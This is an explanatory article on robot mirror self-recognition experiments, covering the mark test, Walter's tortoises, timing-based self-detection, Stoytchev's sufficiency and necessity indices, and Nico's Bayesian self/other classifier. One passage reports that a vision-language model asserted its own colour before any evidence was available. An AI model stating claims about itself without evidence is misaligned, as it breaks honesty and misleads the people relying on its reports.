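# Robot mirror self-recognition experiments and what they show about self-awareness

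## What a mirror task asks of a robot

Mirror self-recognition is the ability to treat one's own reflection as an image of oneself. Psychologists have tested animals and infants for it since around 1970, and since the early 2000s roboticists have tried to build machines with some or all of this ability. Their robots sort moving shapes in a mirror into "self" and "other", work out where a reflected object is, or lift a hand to a spot on their own face. Some builders said their robots were self-aware or even conscious, while others denied both. Part of the disagreement is about words, because "passing the mirror test" has referred to several different performances and "self-awareness" to several different capacities.

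### The mark test

Most of these experiments borrow from the mark test, in which a tester secretly marks the subject where it can see the mark only in a mirror, then watches whether it touches that spot on its own body. The psychologist Gordon Gallup published the procedure for chimpanzees in 1970. In *Self-Recognition in Primates* (1977), he recounted leaving each animal alone with a full-length mirror for ten days. At first the chimpanzees threatened the reflection and called to it as if to a stranger. After two or three days they were using it to groom places they could not otherwise see and to pick food from their teeth. He then anaesthetised them, painted one eyebrow ridge and the opposite ear with a red dye that they could neither smell nor feel, and counted how often they touched the marks, first without the mirror and then with it. Touches rose more than 25-fold when the mirror returned.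 Chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror ignored the same dye. Beulah Amsterdam, working independently, published a version for infants in 1972, in which the mother dabs rouge beside the child's nose. *Robot in the mirror* (Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that Amsterdam passed children who touched the spot, turned their head to observe their nose, pointed to themselves or named themselves.

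Touching the mark takes several steps, and a robot's builder has to supply each of them. The subject has to recognise the figure in the mirror as itself, notice something new on its face, have some motive to respond, work out where on its body the mark is from where it appears in the mirror, and move a hand there. An animal can also touch the mark without recognising itself, if it takes the reflection for another animal with a spot on its brow and then checks its own brow. Hoffmann and colleagues hold that such a touch should not count.

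Researchers disagree about how a subject reaches the conclusion "it's me". The psychologist Robert Mitchell proposes that it depends on two abilities. The first, kinesthetic-visual matching, is the ability to match the felt position or movement of the body to what is seen. The philosopher Alexandria Boyle, in *Mirror Self Recognition and Self-Identification*, explains that the mental picture involved may be little more than a moving outline, with no colour or detail. The second, mirror correspondence, is an understanding that a mirror shows accurately and simultaneously what stands in front of it. Together, they allow the subject to infer that a shape in the mirror that looks and moves as its body does is an image of its body. Mitchell thinks the two abilities make success likely but don't guarantee it. He also proposed a stricter theory, meant to give necessary and sufficient conditions,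 which replaces kinesthetic-visual matching with a full understanding that objects persist and the ability to regard one's own body parts as objects. On that theory, the animal knows that its hand is continuous with the rest of its body and that the mirror reflects the hand, so it infers that the mirror reflects the rest of its body too.

Timing offers a simpler test than appearance. A child in unfamiliar clothes may not match any picture she has of herself, but the figure in the mirror still moves when she moves. Contingency detection means registering that a perceived event depends reliably on one's own action. Some robots do this by measuring the efferent-afferent delay, the time between a motor command and the perceived movement it causes. Others use a forward model, a learned mapping from body state or motor command to the expected sensation. The difference between expected and actual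 sensation is the prediction error, and a small error counts as evidence that the movement is the robot's own.

### Five tasks under one name

Few of the robots reported as passing a mirror test have faced anything like Gallup's procedure. The best known, a Yale humanoid named Nico, labelled reflected motion as its own. In *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, Gold and Scassellati (2007) had Nico learn how its motor activity related to the motion its cameras picked up, and described the result as mirror self-recognition "without social understanding". Yale Alumni Magazine's *I, robot* called Nico the first machine able to identify its own reflection, and quoted Brian Scassellati calling the method "this dumb simple algorithm". The task involves no mark or reaching, and does not strictly require an understanding of mirrors, since comparing motor activity with seen motion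 works the same way on an arm in plain view.

A different task is to tell a reflection from a second robot of identical build. Junichi Takeno and his colleagues at Meiji University in Japan reported this in 2005. Conscious Robots' *Can a robot pass the mirror test?* describes how they compared a small robot's behaviour in front of a mirror with its behaviour in front of other robots, one that it controlled and one that moved by itself. Because the reflection and the other robots look the same, the robot has to judge by how closely the other figure's behaviour matches its own.

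Using a mirror for spatial inference is less like self-recognition than it seems. In 2012 Justin Hart and Scassellati had the robot Nico learn how its arm and cameras relate in space. Nanowerk (2012) traced this work to the paper *Mirror Perspective-Taking with a Humanoid Robot*. Science Illustrated's *Robot learns to recognise itself in a mirror* reported that Nico had passed the mirror test, although the robot identified its hand by a visual marker attached to it. Research on monkeys shows why the two abilities should be distinguished. Monkeys can find food by its reflection, and Japanese macaques have learned to guide a hand they can see only in a mirror, but Boyle points out that the same macaques still failed tests of self-recognition.

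Reaching for a mark on the face comes closest to the original procedure. Hoffmann and colleagues programmed Nao, a small commercial humanoid, to do this. They kept only one of Amsterdam's several criteria, touching the mark.

The last of the five tasks is to say "that is me", or to reach that conclusion by explicit reasoning. Other researchers programmed a Nao to pass a mirror test by logic, and *Robot Passes the Mirror Test by Inner Speech* (2021) used the method named in its title. But a system can make a statement about itself without evidence for it, as a recent experiment showed. In *MIRROR on the Wall*, Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026) put vision-language models (AI models that take in both images and text) in control of a simulated body whose colour the model could learn only from a mirror, and asked each model to walk to the cube of the same colour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose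 correctly in about 90% of episodes. In about 62% it had also named a colour for itself before the mirror came into view, when it had no evidence for the claim.

The label has spread further since 2025. *Body Discovery of Embodied AI*, a simulation study, used it for a task in which an agent must detect its bodies and their reflections. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, applied it to robots that handle ordinary objects with mirrors nearby. Five robot controllers completed between 61% and 73% of their tasks without a mirror. All five did worse with one, and on a mirrored tabletop the worst fell from 66.7% to 4.2%. Some reached for the reflections of objects. This is a weakness in telling objects from their reflections, and it doesn't directly show whether a robot can identify itself.

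Two robots can also make the same movement even though one had to discover what the other was given in advance. *MirrorBench* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests a simulated agent with progressively less information. The agent must move a hand to a mark on its own body, and the scene is the same at every level. At the easiest level, the instructions tell the agent that there is a mirror and give it a template for reasoning about it. The next level removes the template, and the one after that no longer mentions the mirror. At the hardest level, the instructions also omit that the mark is on the agent's own body. Guo and colleagues criticize earlier robot studies for simplifying the test or giving the robot strong prior knowledge. That criticism is fair for most of the robots above, because their designers decided beforehand that there was a self to find and which signal would reveal it.

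### What a pass might be taken to show

Success at a mirror task may show no more than self-detection, which means sorting perceived features into those of one's own body and the rest, without any richer idea of a self. The roboticist Alexander Stoytchev, in *Self Detection In Robots* (2011), claims only this for his own work. He treats it as a plausible early stage on the way to self-recognition, which demands much more. Very simple systems can achieve self-detection. An experiment in *Analyzing Advanced AI Systems Against Definitions of Life and Consciousness* (2025) used two small image classifiers trained briefly on handwritten digits, with no body or mirror. An added module classified pairs of their internal feature vectors as coming from one network or from both, and made no mistakes. The paper describes the result as rudimentary "self-detection" and denies that it confirms self-awareness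 in the phenomenological sense.

A sense of agency is the experience of being the one who causes a movement or effect. Robotics papers often use a less demanding definition. *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model–Driven Robots* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) defines it as attributing actions and their consequences to oneself, and pairs it with body ownership, the attribution of a body as one's own. A robot makes this kind of attribution when it calculates the probability that its own motors caused a movement it sees. A mirror task can't show whether any experience accompanies the calculation.

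In his 1970 report, quoted in Nautilus' *What do animals see in a mirror*, Gallup presented his chimpanzee results as "the first experimental demonstration of a self-concept in a subhuman form". He later included a sense of psychological continuity over time in that concept. Boyle objects that nothing in a mirror task singles out the subject's psychological properties. On her view, passing requires the thought "that's me", in which the subject identifies itself with an object in the world. This is more modest than Gallup's self-concept but goes beyond self-detection. She illustrates it with Winnie the Pooh, who tracks a "woozle" around a thicket until he realises that the footprints are his own. Pooh knew all along that he was walking, but he had not identified himself as the one who left the footprints, and he could have got that identification wrong.

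This is first-person or *de se* knowledge, which is knowing about oneself as oneself, not just about someone who happens to be oneself. A program can attach the label "self" to a patch of an image without having anything like this knowledge. A robot has a better claim to it if the rest of its program uses the label to decide where to put its hand than if it only displays the label. There may be no sharp line here. Bahrick, Moss and Fadil (1996), in *Development of visual self recognition in infancy*, report the view that perceptual and conceptual knowledge of the self differ in degree, not in kind.

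Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. Gallup distinguished having an experience from being aware of having it, and he connected mirror self-recognition with the awareness. An animal that fails the mark test may still feel pain and hunger, while a robot that passes may feel nothing. Anyone who infers experience from a robot's success therefore needs a further premise about which physical or computational processes experience depends on.

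### Grey Walter's tortoises

The problem is older than the mark test. In 1949 W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, showed the press two small wheeled robots called Elmer and Elsie, which he described as tortoises. Each had two vacuum tubes for a brain and a photocell that turned with the front wheel. Holland reconstructed the mechanism from Walter's papers for *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003). In the dark, a steering motor kept the wheel and photocell turning, so the robot wandered in loops and scanned the room. When a moderate light reached the photocell, a relay stopped the steering motor and sent the robot towards the light at full speed.

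Walter had also wired a small lamp to the steering motor to show when the motor was running. The lamp shone while the robot searched for a light and went out when it found one. In front of a mirror, this produced a loop. The photocell detected the lamp's reflection, so the steering stopped and the lamp went out. With no light to follow, the steering started again and the lamp came back on. The robot flickered and jigged at the mirror, which Walter later admitted had surprised him.

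In *Scientific American* in May 1950, Grey Walter wrote that his robot tortoise's movement at a mirror was so specific that a biologist who saw it in a living creature "would be justified" in crediting the creature with self-recognition. In *The Living Brain* (1953), in a passage reproduced in *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance*, he likened the robot to "a clumsy Narcissus" and suggested that an observer of an animal might accept the behaviour as evidence of "some degree of self-awareness". Both remarks are conditional and concern what an observer could conclude from behaviour alone. That observer might be badly wrong, because nothing in the robot's circuit distinguishes its own lamp from any other light. A white surface could set off the dance as well as a mirror could. Two tortoises face to face moved in a different rhythm, so a person watching could tell which situation a tortoise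 was in, but the tortoise kept no record of the difference.

It is uncertain how well the dance worked. Holland doubts that the surviving photograph shows it, because Elsie was carrying a candle much brighter than her lamp, and the track looks more like repeated approaches to the candle's reflection and collisions with the glass. *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance* describes a 2009 visit to builders of replica tortoises in Bristol, who said they could not satisfactorily reproduce the behaviour. An unpublished note in the Institute's archive, probably by Walter, suggests that recognition of self may depend on perceiving one's own effect on the environment. Several later robots work on that principle.

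| Robot | Task | Cue used | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walter's tortoises | None set; "dance" before a mirror | Light of the robot's own lamp | c. 1950 |
| Takeno's small robots | Telling a reflection from an identical robot | Agreement between own and seen behaviour | 2005 |
| Nico (Gold and Scassellati) | Labelling reflected motion as its own | Match between motor activity and seen motion | 2007 |
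| Stoytchev's robot | Sorting seen movement into own and other | Efferent-afferent delay | 2011 |
| Nico (Hart and Scassellati) | Using a mirror for spatial inference | Learned model of its arm and cameras | 2012 |
| Humanoid of Lanillos and colleagues | Labelling reflected motion as its own | Low prediction error, accumulated over time | 2020 |
| Nao (Hoffmann and colleagues) | Reaching for a mark on the face | Departure from the learned appearance of the face | 2020 |
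| Robot with inner speech | Saying "that is me" | Reasoning in words about the reflection | 2021 |

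## Recognising one's own movement by its timing

Walter's tortoises kept no record of when their own lamps had come on, but a robot with a computer can record when it sends a command to its arm and when something starts to move in the camera image. If the same interval between the two keeps recurring, the moving thing probably belongs to the robot.

This interval is called the efferent-afferent delay, after the efferent signals that go out to muscles or motors and the afferent signals that come in from the senses. The delay is never zero, because motors take time to start and software takes time to find motion in an image. It also varies between robots, so each robot has to learn its own.

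The robot issues a motor command and starts a clock, then reads the clock when it detects the first new motion in view. After many repetitions, it uses the recorded delays to set a window, the range of delays it will accept. From then on, it labels any motion that starts inside the window as "self" and any other motion as "other". The method does not use the arm's appearance or position, so the robot can label both the arm and its reflection as "self" by the same rule.

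### Nico's learned window

Michel, Gold and Scassellati (2004), in *Motion-Based Robotic Self-Recognition*, used this method with Nico, a robot the Yale group had modelled on a one-year-old infant. According to Stoytchev, who later compared Nico with his own robot, Nico's delay averaged about 0.5 seconds, and it identified the movements of its hand in a mirror as its own.

*Learning About the Self and Others Through Contingency* (Gold and Scassellati, 2005) describes how the robot finds the motion. Software subtracts each camera frame from the one before and keeps the areas where the brightness has changed by more than a set amount. It draws a box around each area and follows the box from frame to frame. A box that first appears inside the learned window counts as self. In this version, the delay averaged about 0.6 seconds, with a range of almost 0.4 seconds. The window widened at first,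 since a few measurements are unlikely to include the shortest and longest delays, but it hardly changed after about 20 measurements, which took roughly two minutes. Much of the variation in the delay came from the camera images, because subtraction mostly registers the edges of a moving arm and Nico's black arm could partly disappear in front of a dark shadow.

The method's main weakness was that a person could also move at the right moment. In the 2005 tests, a volunteer shook her hand as soon as Nico moved, and the robot labelled some part of the hand as self in 15 of 44 trials (34%). People take around a fifth of a second to react to what they see, which often makes them late enough for the robot to reject their movement. Someone who guessed when the robot would move wouldn't have this delay.

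A stricter rule would reject more human movements, but also more of the robot's own. Suppose a robot's delays follow a bell curve with an average of 0.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.1. A window of two standard deviations either side of the average runs from 0.3 to 0.7 seconds and accepts about 95% of the robot's own movements. Halving the window's width would reject nearly a third of them. Gold and Scassellati accepted a milder form of this trade-off. They discarded the most extreme 5% of the training delays, which kept camera noise from stretching the window but meant that Nico might mislabel some subtle movements of its wrist. The group's later probabilistic version of Nico coped better with people who moved at the same time as the robot.

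Gold and Scassellati saw the learned window as one case of a more general use of timing. An almost immediate response probably comes from the robot's own body. A slightly later one may be an effect on an object, such as a ball that keeps falling after the robot lets go. An even later one probably comes from another agent. They planned to have Nico learn a second window for people's reactions, so it could tell who in a room was engaging with it.

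### Watson's two indices

A single well-timed movement may be a coincidence, so a robot can judge more reliably by tallying matches over many commands. The psychologist John S. Watson worked out a way to do this while studying how babies distinguish themselves from their surroundings. *Self Detection In Robots* summarises his idea that events perfectly contingent on one's own actions come from one's own body, imperfectly contingent events come from outside it, and events with no contingency are ambiguous.

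Watson (1997), in *Contingency and Its Two Indices Within Conditional Probability Analysis*, compares four ways of detecting a contingency: closeness in time, correlation, conditional probability and logical implication. He argues that conditional probability is statistically the most powerful, partly because it provides two measures. The forward measure gives the probability that the event follows the behaviour, and the backward measure gives the probability that the behaviour came before the event. In the two-page student abstract *Robot Self-Recognition Using Conditional Probability-Based Contingency*, Godby and Lane (2006) chose this method for a robot. They wanted robots to account for the intentions and beliefs of others, and reasoned that a robot must first be able to tell itself from another individual.

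Stoytchev built both measures into a robot arm under Watson's names for them, the sufficiency index and the necessity index. A command is sufficient for a movement if the movement always follows it, and necessary if the movement never happens without it. Let C be the number of commands, M the number of times that a visual feature starts to move, and T the number of those starts that fall inside the window. Then:

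- sufficiency index = T / C
- necessity index = T / M

The robot labels a feature as self only if both indices are above 0.75. Stoytchev's verbal definitions match these formulas, but his own formulas and tables swap the names of the two indices. The swap doesn't change his classifications, because both indices must exceed the same threshold.

An invented example shows why the robot needs both. Suppose it issues 100 commands, one every five seconds, and accepts movements that start between about 0.8 and 1.3 seconds after a command. A marker on its wrist starts to move 98 times, and 95 of those starts fall inside the window. The other three are late detections or camera noise. Meanwhile, a passer-by in the background starts a new movement twice a second, or 1,000 times in all. The window is about half a second long, so roughly one of these starts falls inside it after each command.

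| Feature | Commands (C) | Starts of movement (M) | Starts inside the window (T) | Sufficiency (T/C) | Necessity (T/M) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist marker | 100 | 98 | 95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | Self |
| Passer-by | 100 | 1,000 | about 100 | about 1.00 | about 0.10 | Other |

On the sufficiency index alone, the passer-by looks more like part of the robot than the robot's own wrist does. The necessity index corrects this mistake, because nine in ten of the passer-by's movements start at the wrong time. But the necessity index can also mislead on its own. Someone who walked past without pausing would register just one start, and if that start happened to fall inside the window, the necessity index would be a perfect 1.00. The sufficiency index would be only 0.01, because no such movement would have followed the other 99 commands.

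### From a bare arm to a television screen

Stoytchev wanted robots to have this ability because a machine that can change its tools or its whole body needs to keep track of what currently belongs to it. A robot made of identical modules could also check whether a broken module was still attached by seeing whether it moved when the neighbouring module's motors ran.

His own robot was an arm with three working joints, which moved in a vertical plane, and six coloured markers between shoulder and wrist. A camera on a tripod tracked only the markers, so the robot's view of itself was six moving dots. The robot began with motor babbling, making random movements with no goal, much as young infants do. Each session had 500 commands and took about 45 minutes.

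Whenever a marker started to move, the software measured the time since the latest command and added it to a histogram with bins one-thirtieth of a second wide, the interval between camera frames. It then discarded every bin less than half as tall as the highest one and averaged the rest. With the arm alone in view, two sessions gave delays of 1.029 and 1.045 seconds, which differ by less than half a frame. The delay was about twice Nico's because the arm had a slow controller.

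Stoytchev set the width of the window using Weber's law, which holds that the smallest difference an animal can notice is a roughly fixed fraction of the quantity it is judging. He chose a fraction of 25%, in line with estimates of 10% to 30% from animal experiments. With a delay of 1.035 seconds, this gave a window from 0.776 to 1.294 seconds.

The first classification test, again with only the arm in view, exposed a problem with the sufficiency index. A command could move any of seven combinations of the three joints. The wrist markers move with all seven combinations, but the shoulder markers with only four. The shoulder markers' sufficiency index therefore could not rise much above 4/7, or 0.57, and the robot would not have recognised its shoulder as its own. Stoytchev solved this by calculating the index separately for each combination and requiring a high score on at least one. All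 six markers then passed. Watson had not needed this correction because he considered only one kind of action, such as kicking.

Stoytchev then added distractions. In one test a second arm moved at random beside the first, and in another there were six stationary markers on the wall behind the robot. The arm sometimes passed in front of these markers, which made the tracker report movements that had not happened. The robot still classified all twelve markers correctly in both tests. Its own markers scored at least 0.84 on both indices and no other marker scored above 0.23, so the result did not depend on setting the threshold at exactly 0.75. The second arm's necessity scores, between 0.10 and 0.12, are about what chance would produce, because the window takes up about half a second of each five-second cycle.

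In the last experiment, the robot's camera faced a television showing the robot's arm live, filmed by a second camera, to test whether the robot would classify the six markers on the screen as self. At first it failed to do so for three of them, because the screen was too small to show the arm in every pose. The worst-affected marker was visible only 62% of the time. Stoytchev changed the software to skip any command after which a marker was visible in fewer than 80% of the relevant frames. The robot then classified five of the six markers as self. The sixth, a yellow marker, reached only 0.64 on the necessity index, because its colour on the screen looked much like that of the wall. To Stoytchev's knowledge, no robot had detected itself on a television before. Elsewhere he used such an image to guide the arm's reaching.

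By the end of this experiment, the robot had labelled six markers on its arm and five on a screen as "self". The classifier did not link the two groups or record that one was a picture of the other. A chimpanzee that uses a mirror to pick its teeth has to relate the image to its body. The timing method only gives the arm and its image the same label. The same limit applies to Nico, which recognised its reflected motion as easily as it found its real hand.

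### Delayed images, people in step and motionless bodies

In another of Stoytchev's tests, the second arm copied the first with a delay of 20 frames, or 0.66 seconds. Somewhat to his surprise, this was the easiest case for the robot. An arm that always starts 0.66 seconds late almost never starts inside the window, and the robot correctly labelled every marker on the copying arm as "other".

Stoytchev had only one robot, however, so he made the second arm from the robot's own footage, which he flipped left to right, delayed and pasted into the picture. One could equally describe the copy as the robot's own image in a delayed electronic mirror, in which case the robot got the answer wrong. The timing method cannot choose between the two descriptions. With this window, an image of the robot that lags by more than about a quarter of a second counts as other, even though the robot causes every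 movement in it.

The test also worked only because the robot already had the correct delay. When the robot had to learn its delay with the copying arm in view, the histogram had two peaks, near 1.0 and 1.7 seconds, and the software estimated the delay at 1.36 seconds. A window around that figure would run from 1.02 to 1.70 seconds, so it would miss some of the robot's own movements and include some of the copies. Stoytchev left the algorithm unchanged. He argued that nobody is imitated continuously for so long in real life, and that animals rewarded after several different delays also learn the average. The first argument is reasonable for an imitator but less reassuring for a robot that does its early learning in front of a delayed video screen, especially since Stoytchev's robot "imprints" on its delay and never revises it.

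A person who moves in step with the robot would cause the opposite error. Anyone whose movements reliably started within a quarter of a second of the arm's would score highly on both indices and count as part of the robot. Scoring over hundreds of commands protects against chance matches, but not against someone who consistently moves with the arm. Few people could do this with an arm that moves at random. If someone matched the arm on only half of the commands, the sufficiency index would be 0.5 and the person would still count as other. Stoytchev did not test this with a live person.

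Stoytchev says that his method finds causes, whereas the earlier robots relied on probabilities, but he also notes that both indices estimate conditional probabilities. The babbling better supports a causal reading. Because the robot chooses its commands at random, anything else in the room is unlikely to move in time with them by accident, so a feature that does is probably responding to them. But a robot can also move things that are not part of its body. A stick in its gripper would pass the test, and so would a toy that obeyed the same motor commands.

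Head movements cause a similar problem. When a robot turns its camera, the whole room shifts in the image promptly after the command. Stoytchev avoided this by fixing his camera to a tripod. Nico had a movable neck, and Gold and Scassellati accepted that a full solution would require the robot to represent objects in a way that stays the same when its viewpoint changes. They thought it would be simpler to tell the robot in advance which motors change its view.

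The method works from movement, so it has nothing to measure when the robot is still. Gold and Scassellati wrote in 2005 that Nico could not pass the mirror test used with chimpanzees and infants, because it labelled only the parts of itself that were moving at the time. They hoped to extend the label to parts at rest, perhaps by having the robot learn the colour of its moving arm. Stoytchev's robot arm did better because it kept each marker's scores after the movement stopped. But it needed distinct markers that the camera could track reliably, which Stoytchev lists as a limitation.

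Timing alone would not be enough to pass the mark test. A spot of dye on the face moves when the face does, so its timing could show the robot that the spot is on its body. But the robot would also need some record of how it normally looks to tell that the spot is new or out of place.

Stoytchev thinks self-recognition requires a much more detailed representation of the body than self-detection does. He leaves aside the social kinds of self-awareness that children develop up to the age of four or five, and he thinks it premature to use his model to explain how animals detect themselves. Watson's earlier *Detection of self* (1994) similarly limits its account of infants to the "existential self", a perceptual sensitivity that separates self from nonself at least for a moment. Watson called this simpler than the "categorical self", a conceptual awareness that involves memory and a grasp of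 one's own unique features.

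## Weighing "self" against "someone else" with probabilities

Nico's learned window and Stoytchev's two indices each set a threshold and label any object that fails to meet it "other", whether it is a person, a second robot or a flicker in the camera image. In 2007, Gold and Scassellati replaced Nico's threshold with software that scored three explanations for each object and chose the one that best accounted for the object's whole history of movement.

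### Three explanations for each object

The software processes about nine frames per second. In each frame, it records whether an object is moving and whether Nico's motors are running, each as a yes or no.

The simplest model treats movement as noise. An inanimate object should appear to move only when the camera makes an error or someone drops the object, so this model needs only one number, the chance of movement in any frame. In the "self" model, Nico's motors cause the movement, so it needs two numbers, the chance that the object moves when the motors are running and the chance that it moves when they are not. The "animate other" model uses the same two numbers, but the motors (or muscles) belong to someone else and Nico has no record of when they run.

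The likelihood of an explanation is the probability of the observed movements if that explanation is true. Let M be the object's state in a given frame (moving or still) and Φ the state of Nico's motors (on or off). Then:

- L(noise) = ∏ P(M)
- L(self) = ∏ P(M | Φ)
- L(other) = Σ P(h) ∏ P(M | h)

The symbol ∏ means multiplying the values for all the frames together. In the last formula, h is one possible on-off history of the other agent's motors, and Σ means adding the results for every such history. Eight frames allow 256 histories, and each further frame doubles the number. The software avoids listing them by using the standard forward algorithm, which keeps one running probability for "on" and one for "off" and updates both in each frame. The algorithm also needs the chance that a resting agent starts to move and the chance that a moving one stops. Nico takes both from its own motor activity,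 which assumes that people start and stop roughly as it does.

Gold and Scassellati also gave each explanation a prior probability: 0.8 for noise and 0.1 each for self and other, which they expected to be rarer. The probability that an object is Nico itself is then

P(self) = 0.1 L(self) / [0.8 L(noise) + 0.1 L(self) + 0.1 L(other)].

The priors reduce mistakes when an object first appears, but a few seconds of movement usually outweigh them.

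### An eight-frame example

After training, Nico's probability of movement was about 0.02 under the noise model. Under the self model, it was about 0.73 with the motors running and 0.11 with them off. The 0.73 is well below 1, probably because the arm takes a moment to reach a speed the camera can detect and the tracking sometimes fails.

Suppose an object stays still for four frames while Nico's motors are off, then moves for four frames while they are on. The self model gives each still frame a probability of 1 − 0.11 = 0.89 and each moving frame 0.73. Its likelihood is 0.89⁴ × 0.73⁴, or about 0.18. The noise model's likelihood is 0.98⁴ × 0.02⁴, or about 1.5 in ten million.

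The "other" model needs probabilities for starting and stopping, and the values used here are only illustrative. Nico's arm moved for about one second in every five, or nine frames of movement to 36 of rest, which suggests a chance per frame of roughly 0.03 of starting and 0.1 of stopping. With even odds on the motor state in the first frame, the forward algorithm gives a likelihood of about 0.0034. This is some 50 times lower than the self model's, although both models use the same two movement probabilities. The gap arises because the self model uses a record of when the motors started, whereas the other model covers a start in any frame, and a start in exactly the fifth was unlikely beforehand.

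Now suppose the object moves as before but Nico's motors run in the opposite pattern, on for four frames and then off. The self likelihood falls to 0.27⁴ × 0.11⁴, about 7.8 in ten million. The other two likelihoods do not change, because neither depends on Nico's motors.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood, motors in step | Probability, motors in step | Likelihood, motors opposite | Probability, motors opposite |
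|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.8 | 0.00000015 | under 0.01% | 0.00000015 | 0.03% |
| Self | 0.1 | 0.18 | 98.1% | 0.00000078 | 0.02% |
| Animate other | 0.1 | 0.0034 | 1.9% | 0.0034 | 99.9% |

In the earlier version, Nico's arm lost its "self" label as soon as it stopped moving. This software multiplies probabilities over an object's whole history, so the label lasts longer, though not indefinitely. When the motors are off, a perfectly still object fits the noise model slightly better than the self model, at 0.98 per frame against 0.89. With the learned values, about half a minute of complete stillness after a single sweep would be enough for the software to label the arm inanimate again. This did not happen in the experiments because the arm moved every five seconds.

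### Four minutes of learning, then a mirror

Nico began each trial with all three movement probabilities set to 0.5, values that Gold and Scassellati called implausible. With these values, the three models make identical predictions, so they can't distinguish the arm from any other object. The software counts how often each object moves with the motors on and with them off, and weights each count by the current probability that the object belongs to the model being updated. Since the arm moves mostly when the motors run, the self model's probabilities of movement with the motors on and off become different. The arm then fits the self model better than other objects do, so it has more influence on that model's later updates. Gold and Scassellati had expected the robot to need an initial hint that movement is more likely when the motors are running, and were surprised that it did not.

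The learning phase lasted four minutes, with no mirror and no feedback on whether the labels were right. Distractions included light fixtures that the software had failed to filter out and students passing in the hall. The arm often left the camera's view, or the tracker lost it. Each time the arm reappeared, the tracker registered it as a new object, and Nico quickly classified it correctly from scratch.

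Gold and Scassellati then froze the learned values so that Nico could not adjust to the mirror they placed in front of it. Afterwards, Gold sat in front of the robot for two minutes without seeing its classifications. He checked his watch, drank from a bottle of water and juggled, which gave Nico examples of near stillness, occasional movement and constant movement.

Gold and Scassellati ran the procedure 20 times, resetting the values each time. In every trial, Nico classified the reflection as "self" after one complete movement of its arm, and classified Gold as "animate other" about as quickly. Its confidence that the reflection was "self" occasionally dipped slightly. The researchers attributed these dips to the short lag between the start of the motors and the first visible movement, when the self model predicts movement that the camera cannot yet detect.

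The repetitions are good evidence that the learning is reliable from a poor start. They are weaker evidence of how well the method works with different people, because all 20 trials used the same person, who was not trying to copy the robot.

### People who copy the robot

Nico's timing window had been vulnerable to imitation. Gold and Scassellati published a journal version of the new method in 2009, *Using probabilistic reasoning over time to self-recognize*. Stoytchev's *Self Detection In Robots* reports that a person who tried to mimic the robot did not confuse it. Reactor's *Man in the Mirror* (2008), a popular account of the Yale work, said the robot could tell an impostor from its own reflection in as little as five seconds unless the impostor kept time perfectly.

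The figures from the eight-frame example give a rough idea of how accurate an imitator would have to be to pass as "self". Suppose someone copies every sweep exactly but starts and stops two frames late, a lag of about 0.2 seconds. For each sweep, the mismatched frames make the "self" likelihood about 480 times lower than it would be for a perfect match. The "other" likelihood is about 850 times lower than that same perfect-match value, because the "other" model has no record of when the person's movements start and stop, so "self" is still narrowly favored. With a lag of three frames, "other" is favored by about twelve to one per sweep.

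So the method still has a kind of time window, between 0.2 and 0.3 seconds wide with these illustrative values, although nobody set it directly. Human reaction time is about 0.2 seconds, so a quick imitator would come close to the limit. But few people would also match the length of every sweep, and each extra mismatched frame counts against "self". Stoytchev's report is therefore believable for an ordinary imitator, but it isn't a guarantee for every imitator.

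### Why a perfect double counts as self

With this method, Nico could not distinguish its reflection from a double that moved in exactly the same frames. The formulas use only an object's movements and the record of Nico's motors, so all three likelihoods would be the same for both objects, and Nico would have to give them the same label.

More observation would not help Nico detect the double. L(self) is calculated from Nico's actual motor history, and L(other) is a weighted average of the same quantity over all possible motor histories. If Nico's own history fits the object's movements at least as well as any other, that average can't exceed L(self). On the illustrative values, each sweep that the double matched would multiply the odds in favour of "self" by about 850.

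*Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) raises a related objection to timing methods: two robots of the same make will have very similar delays, so a delay cannot identify a particular robot. The objection is correct but less serious than it seems, because Nico can distinguish itself from an identical robot even though its movement probabilities are not unique either. The two robots get their commands at different times, so a twin on its own random schedule would soon move while Nico's motors were off. The twin would be a problem only if someone sent both robots the same commands.

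Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020), in *Robot self/other distinction*, likewise expected a later robot, which gathers evidence by a free-energy method, to take a perfectly synchronised agent for itself. They noted that people too would feel they controlled an arm that always moved with their commands. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the robot is meant to identify its own body or the sensations it generates. Butz, Hafner and Lanillos (2026), in *Building a robotic self*, reduce the problem of a minimal robotic self to "am I generating those sensations?", and leave out phenomenal experience. If one set of commands drives both Nico and its twin, the answer for the twin is arguably yes, even though the twin is not Nico's body.

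The reflection is not Nico's body either. Nico labels it "self" because its movement follows Nico's motors, and Nico would label the twin "self" for the same reason.

### What Nico did not do

Gold and Scassellati acknowledged that Nico had not taken a complete mirror test. The experiment used no mark, and Nico had not learned its own appearance or how to relate a place in the mirror to a place on its body.

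The label "self" also covered only the arm. The software found objects by subtracting the background, so it could not detect anything that had not moved since the experiment began, including the rest of Nico. Gold and Scassellati suggested that software that measured depth could connect the arm to the body and apply one label to both, but they did not build this.

They thought most of the missing parts would be fairly easy to add. A robot could learn its appearance by applying machine learning to the image regions it had already labelled "self". They advised against making too much of reaching, since trained pigeons can use a mirror to find blue dots on their own bodies. They thought it would be harder to reproduce the human understanding that a reflection is an illusion or a representation of oneself, and were unsure how far any other species shares it. They also suggested that the mirror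 test may measure only an ability to adapt to new kinds of visual feedback.

Nico learned in four minutes what takes children nearly two years. To explain the difference, Gold and Scassellati proposed that animals may learn more complicated models, which take longer to train and also predict where a limb should appear. Those predictions fail in a mirror, which shows the limb in a different place. Nico's model doesn't predict position, so it works on a reflection without adjustment.

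Nico's self-recognition was partly the work of its designers. Hoffmann and colleagues judged that most work on robot self-recognition, including this, was "largely engineered". Nico learned its movement probabilities and estimated from its own behaviour how often agents start and stop, but Gold and Scassellati supplied the three categories, the priors and the idea that a self is whatever moves with the motors. Gold told Yale Daily News that people often overstate what robots' programs can do.

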